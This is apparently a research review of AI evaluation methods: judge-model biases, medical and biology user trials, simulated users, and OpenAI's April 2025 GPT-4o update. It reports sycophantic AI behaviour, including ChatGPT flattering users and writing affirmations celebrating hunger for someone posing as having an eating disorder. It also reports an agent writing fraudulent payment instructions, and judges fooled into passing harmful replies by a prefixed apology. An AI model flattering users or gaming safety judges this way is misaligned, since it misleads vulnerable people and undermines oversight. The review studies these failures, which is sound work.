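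The judge's instructions may be part of the trouble. The French team pointed out that they had asked the judge to identify each task's type, which the testers already knew. A judge that misidentified the type would apply the wrong rule for passing.

Disagreement also varied by language, and was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task. Judge D correctly failed an agent that had written fraudulent payment instructions in English, but passed the Telugu version. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the human graders. Some rates in the appendices on individual languages exceed the headline ranges. For Mandarin, judge D disagreed with human graders on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leakage tasks. The Australian team, which graded the Mandarin runs, attributes the higher leakage figure partly to runs that people had marked as impossible to grade, which the headline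 formula excludes.

The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard, because graders sometimes saw different things in the same record and some marked runs as ungradable more readily than others. The Australian team reports a pass rate of 12% and the Japanese team 28% for what appear to be the same 25 English runs by agent B on requests that needed care.

Tests of other judges also show that leniency is common but not universal. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic model Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, in Fanar's case by up to twenty to one. ChatGPT wrongly flagged acceptable replies more often than it missed violations. The judge in *MUSE* (2026) was also too strict. It caught 94% of the replies that people considered compliant with a harmful request, but people agreed with only 58% of its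 "compliant" labels.

### What sways a judge

Researchers can test a judge for bias by changing something irrelevant to safety and checking whether the verdict changes. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges this way, using 2,303 pairs of replies to risky prompts. One test paired each reply with a copy that differed only in some superficial way, such as an apology at the start. The two were equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie.

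Most of the judges preferred the copy with the apology. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that copy's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate. But Cohere's Command R preferred the copy without the apology, and the larger Command R Plus called nearly every pair a tie. Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology usually accompanies a safe reply. A judge that has learned this association will give credit for the apology even when harmful text follows it, as in the bank message example.

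A second test used replies from two different models, as a real comparison would. Adding an apology to one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order in which the judge saw the replies changed it by up to 29 points. Some judges favoured the first reply and others the second.

Length affected the judges' choices much less than researchers expected. Rewording a reply to make it longer changed win rates by less than 2.5 points, and in the test with near-identical copies, several judges preferred the shorter one. Earlier studies found that judges favor long answers, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer answers in those studies could also have been better. Judges may also favor the style of their own model family, a tendency called self-enhancement bias. Earlier work found it in general grading, but the safety experiment did not isolate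 it.

Those judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the verdicts of some newer ones are much harder to change. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 replies, leaving the replies themselves unchanged, and compared verdicts from eight judges. One judge was a simple keyword program. The other seven used six models, with GPT-4o-mini counted twice because it graded under two rubrics. The researchers also had most of the judges grade the original replies repeatedly, to measure how often their verdicts changed on identical text.

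The most effective addition, a brief refusal, turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. That judge gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.5% of unaltered replies. The same addition changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. A different sentence changed 12.3% of the verdicts of Llama Guard 4, which is built specifically to filter unsafe content, while hardly any addition affected a similar product from OpenAI. A judge's overall capability therefore does not reliably predict how easily its verdicts can be changed. In the 2025 study, too, larger models agreed with people more often, but their verdicts were not consistently harder to change.

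Zhou and colleagues reduced the figure from 19.9% to 1.7% by giving GPT-4o-mini a stricter rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content. The original rubric already included a warning about replies that refuse and then comply, so a warning alone was not enough.

A panel of different judges voting together can also reduce bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's best panel combined judges with opposite order biases. It was steadier than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts. A panel also does not always beat its best member. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to people showing signs of psychosis, a panel of three reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while Gemini alone reached 0.75.

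### What judges do with less fluent text

If judges are lenient toward polished writing, they might also be harsh toward clumsy writing. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) offer evidence from 26 small models, which often write short, incoherent or irrelevant replies. They ran the models on four sets of safety prompts and converted the verdicts to a common scale of 0 for harmful, 0.5 for ambiguous and 1 for safe. They also gave the models a multiple-choice test of social bias, which needs no judge.

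The judges mostly rated poor text as ambiguous, the middle category. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, GPT-4o marked 55% of the replies from 16 of the models as ambiguous, and a large Llama model marked 47%. On a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, the figures were 6% and 3%. Ambiguous verdicts were more common for prompts that produced less fluent replies, as measured by how unpredictable the wording was to another language model. They were also more common when replies were less coherent or less relevant to the prompt.

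The middle score makes averages hard to interpret. A model that answers 100 harmful requests with gibberish gets the same 0.5 average as one that refuses 50 of them and helps with the other 50. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with ambiguous replies counted as harmful, safe or in between, or left out. With GPT-4o as the judge on HarmBench, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places out of 16.

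The study used no human verdicts and found only correlations, so it can't show that poor fluency caused the ambiguity. Hard prompts may produce both bad writing and unclear behaviour. "Ambiguous" is also often the right label for gibberish, as Shaik and colleagues acknowledge. The joint test does suggest that weaker output is harder to judge correctly. In Kiswahili, judge D disagreed with people on 22% of agent A's fraud tasks and 53% of agent B's. The Kenyan team attributed the difference to agent B's incomplete or ambiguous responses.

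Fluency therefore seems to make it easier for a judge to reach a clear verdict, but it is less certain that fluency also makes the verdict too generous. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wu and Aji in which models rated fluent but factually wrong answers above correct ones. In Zhou and colleagues' own safety test, sentences that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and a smaller share for every other judge. The sentences with the largest effects also made a claim, for example about the purpose of the request. GPT-4o-mini did make mistakes more often on prose than on code. The added refusal changed 46% of its verdicts on disinformation and none on malware, although there were only 17 malware replies.

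Other causes of judges' errors have little to do with fluency. Order bias depends on where a reply appears, and many errors in the joint test came from misunderstanding the task or the rule for passing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on financial advice, where a harmful answer can look much like a sound one. Fluency may make such an answer more convincing, but a judge also needs to know enough about finance to see what is wrong with it. On this evidence, fluency is probably not the main cause.

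### How often people agree with judges, and with each other

Judge models are inexpensive and fairly consistent. Zhou and colleagues used eight judges to grade up to seven versions of each of 600 replies for less than $10 in fees. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their test, eight of the 11 judges changed at most 1.6% of their verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo was the least consistent, at 5.7%, but the changes largely cancelled out and moved win rates by no more than one point.

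Human graders often disagree, especially when a rubric asks for fine distinctions. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two people grading refusals reached a kappa of 0.85 to 0.89 on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had refused, but only 0.20 to 0.29 on five-point scales for psychological grounding and relevance. Kappa treats a one-point difference on such a scale as complete disagreement, so the low figures exaggerate how much the graders disagreed, but they still differed too much for an automatic judge to match both closely.

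Some recent safety papers report that automatic judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The table below gives figures from *MUSE*, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), *Chain of Risk* (2026) and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026).

| Source | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 94.8%, kappa 0.90 | 89.0%, kappa 0.80 |
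| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *Chain of Risk*, final replies | kappa 0.74 | kappa 0.68 |
| *MUSE*, first dividing line | kappa 0.61 | kappa 0.56 |
| *MUSE*, second dividing line | kappa 0.57 | kappa 0.69 |

The judge in the first row is a small model, and another small model did even better in the same comparison, with a kappa of 0.94. These results are much better than the 62 to 71% agreement that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025, but the judges in that study had to decide which of two replies was safer, which is often harder than deciding whether one reply helps with a harmful request.

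The comparison with human agreement can also make the judge look better than it is. In the first row, the judge is compared with the human graders' consensus, which smooths out individual mistakes, while the graders are compared with each other as individuals. The samples were also small, at 97 replies for the judge's figure in the first row and 80 for *Chain of Risk*. In *MUSE*, the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other under one cutoff between safe and unsafe, and less under another.

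A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant imagine a test set in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A judge that only checked for apologies would agree with people most of the time on that set, but would fail on replies that apologise and comply anyway. In their experiment, the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the most robust. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also warns that judges can fail systematically on replies unlike those used to check them. A tester who switches to a new model, language or type of attack therefore needs a new sample of human verdicts, even if the judge agreed well with the previous sample.

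Human grading also does not make up for a narrow set of prompts. People who probe a system over several turns can find failures that single-prompt tests miss. Part of that advantage comes from the longer conversation, which an automatic test can also use. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a judge model scored each message along with all the earlier ones, so it could detect gradual changes such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. Red-teamers still have the advantage over a fixed list of prompts that they can change direction when a reply surprises them. Once they have found a failure, a judge model can check thousands of other conversations for it, if people have confirmed that the judge recognises it.

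## Two randomised trials in which people used the model

A reply can satisfy both judge models and human graders and still fail to help the user, who may have left out a symptom, misunderstood the advice or ignored it. Researchers can test whether a model helps by comparing people who use it for a task with people who work without it. Two randomised trials from February 2026 made this comparison, one with medical advice for the public and the other with beginners in a biology laboratory. The models had done very well on tests of knowledge, but people with access to them did not do significantly better on the main measures in either trial.

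### Ten medical scenarios and a control group

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and where to seek care. Andrew Bean also led the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks. For this trial, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024, through a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them up to two written scenarios. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Each described the patient's symptoms and gave details of their life and medical history, some of which were irrelevant.

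Participants chose one of five levels of care, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the doctors' combined list.

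The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before replying. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

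### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios to the models without a participant. This let them compare what a model could do alone, what it mentioned in conversation and what the participant finally wrote down.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
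| Participant names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, for example, just under half of the control group's would be. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. They were correct 43% of the time overall and tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

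Some of the loss came from what people typed. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One person apparently held information back to test the model's suggestions against it.

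The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the person gave more details. In two others, the model responded mainly to a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to the same British user.

In the worst case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light in very similar words. The model correctly recommended emergency care to one and recommended lying down in a dark room to the other. A grader who read only the first conversation would have passed the model. Some users redirected a conversation successfully after an error. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common any of these mistakes is.

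An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were on the list. Someone picking from the model's suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. Two participants seem to have relied on how confident or human the model sounded. The trial did not test whether fluent writing made the choice harder.

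The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap between people and models. One matching condition was enough for an answer to count as correct, so listing more conditions gave more chances to be right, and participants listed few. The gap is also much smaller for the level of care, which determines whether a patient gets treatment in time. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. Better communication with users would therefore not be enough to fix the advice on where to seek care.

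Doctors ask questions when a description is incomplete, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. In a textbook case, someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, and have much less experience of the free-form decisions that doctors learn to make in practice.

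Two later papers propose directly testing how models question people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks start with a case that someone has already put into words, so they never test the stage at which many of the trial's conversations went wrong. It recommends scoring whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects unsafe plans. *CARE-Bench* (2026) includes messages as short as "I feel dizzy", to which the best response is a question. If the person reports weakness on one side of the body, they need an ambulance, but if they only skipped a meal and soon recovered, they may need only simple advice. A long reply that mixes home remedies, emergency warnings and questions could contain all the right content and still leave the person unsure what to do.

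### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have predicted their results. The first was MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions on the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users' answers in the matching scenario were correct.

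The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, partly because MedQA had only six suitable questions on tinnitus and ten on brain bleeds, so a single answer could change a score on those topics by 10 to 17 percentage points. The small number of questions does not explain as easily why the models' exam scores were higher than their users' results in 56 of 60 comparisons.

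The other test replaced the participants with simulated patients. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. They ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both clearly better than the real participants. They were still about 34 percentage points worse at naming a condition than the models working alone, while real participants were at least 60 points worse.

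A simulation that was too optimistic by a constant amount would still be useful, because a developer could correct for it. The researchers therefore tested whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating people's scores to simulated scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that an extra 10 points in the simulation went with an extra 10 points among people, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score did not help predict people's scores. The table gives the slopes with their 95% margins of error.

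| Model consulted | Slope for level of care | Slope for relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation had no predictive value for naming a condition and a little for choosing the level of care. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients had all chosen the level of care correctly or all chosen it wrongly, so a slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios where every simulated patient succeeded than on those where every one failed. This helps somewhat in finding the hardest cases, but the margins of error are wide, and ten copies of the same patient that all make the same choice cannot show how often real people will go wrong.

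### Building a more realistic user

The simulated patients in the medical trial were basic, so better ones might have done more. Simulated users now play the customer in many tests of AI agents, which gives developers a strong reason to improve them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses tools to handle a customer's request. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did on every aspect of quality, and more capable models did not reliably simulate people more faithfully. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this effect an "easy mode" created by users who are too polite and forgiving.

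However, the errors can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran the shopping tasks from τ-bench with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a company relying on them would know least about how well its product served those customers.

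One cause is how testers write the instructions. In τ-bench, the simulated customer receives a goal and cannot drop it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the test therefore fixes the customer's willingness in advance, although real customers often change their minds. Similarly, Bean and colleagues gave their simulated patients the full case description and told them to invent nothing, so these patients had little reason to describe a symptom badly or forget it.

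Several teams have tried to make simulated users more realistic. The survey reports that assistants appeared to perform substantially worse when the simulated users were models trained on real people's side of conversations with assistants. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) used the records and conversations of 150 real patients to correct simulated patients who were too uniform, formal and emotionally flat. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the simulated users have a record that the assistant cannot see, and they may leave out relevant facts or start from a false belief. Similar problems occurred in the trial's transcripts, but the report uses its simulated conversations to create training data, not to predict how people will fare.

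Most of this work checks whether a simulated user resembles a real one. For example, *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) used a judge model to score the resemblance and compared its choices with human labels. The choices matched the labels in 80.5% of cases when the judge's scores for two simulations were one point apart, and in 97.4% when they were at least three points apart. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) goes further and compares the range of behaviour across many users. The ten identical patients in the medical trial lacked that range. But a simulated patient can sound realistic and still choose the correct suggestion more often than a person would, so anyone who wants to replace a trial with a simulation has to show that the two give similar results.

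### Old models and written cases

All three models in the medical trial date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models might recover some of the lost information by asking better questions and telling users plainly which suggestion matters most. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The models in their trial already answered most exam questions correctly, which gives some reason to doubt that higher scores would help users.

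*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a newer product, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers ran 60 cases written by clinicians under 16 sets of conditions, producing 960 replies. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of all emergency cases it recommended care that was not urgent enough. When a case mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were almost 12 times as high, and most of the changes were toward less urgent care. Real users often pass on such opinions. No members of the public took part, so the study did not measure how users would have described the same symptoms or whether they would have followed the advice.

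The written scenarios limit the medical trial in a different way. Participants read about an imaginary patient, for a payment of £2.25, although the University of Oxford's press release described people seeking help with "their own symptoms". Someone who is ill has more reason to take care and can answer questions that the scenario does not cover. But a sick person has no tidy written description of their symptoms to copy from, and pain or fear can make it harder to think. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

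Having a control group that faced the same scenarios makes the comparison between chatbots and other sources more reliable. But Bean and colleagues go too far when they say on their project page that "we are better off" searching online or using our own judgment. The control group was better at naming conditions but not significantly better at choosing the level of care. The scenarios also covered common conditions, many of which people can recognise or look up easily, and a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones.

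Even doctors have difficulty deciding when to believe a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. They were not told in advance that the model's answers to some of the questions were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was mistaken.

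### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The second trial concerned a worry among governments and AI companies that models could help untrained people learn laboratory skills that they might misuse. Much of the evidence for this comes from knowledge tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites one on which the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists. But the test is written, and laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that people usually learn by watching and practising.

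For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The staff who assessed their work did not know who was in which group.

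Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either, although the model group did better on four of the five. The largest effect was on a core task that 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group completed. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, that difference was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

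A result of four against five cannot show that the models made no difference, because the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than two and a half times the chance without access. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise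 a success rate of 6.6% to about 9%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

People with models also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of them. This matters for judging the risk because a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given longer, though the trial ended before it could show whether they would.

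Even the more favourable figures fall well short of the predictions in a companion study, where specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27.0% of the model group and 12.0% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. High scores on biology knowledge tests seem to have made models look more dangerous in a beginner's hands than they were in mid-2025, whereas in the medical trial a high MedQA score made a chatbot look more helpful to patients than it was.

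Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks overstated the models' usefulness to beginners partly because experts write the questions, in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct no more often. Heavier use of the models did not predict success on the task that most people completed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

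The trial tested separate skills at one site, with the equipment already in place, so it did not measure whether a beginner could carry out a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since models, the tools built around them and people's skill in using them have all improved. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the three companies whose models the participants used. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board and commented on parts of the design but had no authority over the design. Advance registration and blind assessment also limit how far a funder's interests could have affected the main result.

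### The same question at a computer

Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer, and found a large benefit. They recruited 57 beginners and set them problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with models did better on seven of the eight. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The figure in the abstract's phrase "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio.

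The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in technology is unlikely to explain the contrast. The tasks are a more likely reason, because a model can directly supply the text answers for a computer-based test, but in a laboratory the user still has to carry out the work. The participants also differed, and some of Zhang's had experience in testing language models. Zhang's group was small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice tasks. They alternated between working with and without models, though, which reduces the effect of differences in ability.

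As in the medical trial, the models often did better without the user. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the best model alone scored 60.5%, while beginners with access to several models scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of them rejected advice they should have taken. The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

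Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. This shows that a developer who looked only at the laboratory trial could underestimate how much models help with planning and analysis. But the experts had no access to models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a beginner with a chatbot may not be able to do an expert's job.

### Choosing what to count

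The result of the laboratory trial depends on which outcome is measured. The model group was slightly behind on completed sequences but ahead on steps reached. Both measures are reasonable, since completion is closer to the harm that people worry about, while progress through the steps is more sensitive when hardly anyone finishes.

Medical researchers face the same choice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that outcomes closely connected to the model, such as whether a doctor's diagnosis was correct, may matter less to patients than outcomes such as death. But many other things affect whether a patient dies, so the model's contribution is harder to isolate.

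*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without help from a model, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. After adjustment, the odds of failure with the model were 0.77 times those without it, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. This is consistent with both a substantial benefit and a slight harm, which shows how large a study has to be to measure effects on patients' health directly. The trial also tested trained clinicians, who can reject bad advice more easily than the public can.

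Asking people what they think of a chatbot is much cheaper than running a randomised trial. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that most of the evidence on chatbots for assessing symptoms consists of people's reports and intentions. The laboratory trial is a reason to be careful with such evidence. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had models came to find them less helpful.

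Trials with participants are also slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released several generations of newer models. Companies are unlikely to repeat a trial of that size for every update. It would be more practical to run one occasionally and use its results to check the cheaper tests run in between. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so anyone who builds a simulated patient can check whether it fails on the same scenarios as the participants did.

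## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. All of it was quicker to collect than a randomised trial, and most of it was favourable. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

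The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Some of the results were merely silly, while others were dangerous. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that ChatGPT told a user who was mocking it that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

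### What each check found

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the checks an update goes through before release.

| Check | How it works | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
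| Safety evaluations | Tests that mostly cover harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Small A/B test | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and usage | The users seemed to like it |

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. OpenAI's tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions this way. Users preferred the answers from one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

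OpenAI therefore had two conflicting kinds of human evidence. It followed the users, who were more numerous but less expert, and released HH.

The A/B test may well have shown correctly which version people liked, but OpenAI needed to know whether the new version was better for them. Approval is a poor measure of that when the fault is flattery. A user told that their business plan is brilliant cannot tell that the model would have praised almost any plan. The spot checkers had a firmer standard because they knew OpenAI's written rules for its models, which already discouraged sycophancy.

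Accounts differ on how clearly the experts described the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overruled a fairly specific diagnosis. Some of the reporters' sources were anonymous, while OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague.

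Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be overruling the spot checks because of automatic tests and A/B results. The criticism is fair, but a single case can't show that experts' doubts should always decide whether an update ships. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

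The public complaints that followed are not a representative sample either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's "most vocal users", so most people may have gone on liking HH while a minority recognised the flattery.

### How users' ratings may have changed the model

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies with high combined scores more likely. The result depends on how much weight each signal has.

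Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply gets the higher combined score, 0.77 to 0.62. If the two signals have equal weight and their scores stay the same, the flattering reply comes out ahead, 0.70 to 0.65.

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

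If that is right, the A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed. It counted the same kind of ratings that the model had just learned to get, so good results were likely whether or not the answers had improved.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the possible causes. Later research suggests that people's ratings do not always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets of human choices between replies. In one of Anthropic's datasets, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, drawn from a public site where people vote on models, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In the third, which sampled people in five countries, they were almost equal.

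Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreeing was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public site favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while people in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. None of this data came from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it does not rule out OpenAI's explanation, but it suggests that the effect of human ratings depends on who the raters are and what they are asked.

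Replacing people with judge models would not necessarily remove the pressure to flatter users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of the instructions rewarded agreement. They then trained a small model with each set of instructions. On average, the resulting models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained with instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers picked values likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that the problem can arise but does not measure how common it is.

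Their results also support OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as the one updated in April, and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The profiles were synthetic and always matched the question, which real memories often do not.

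### The test that was missing

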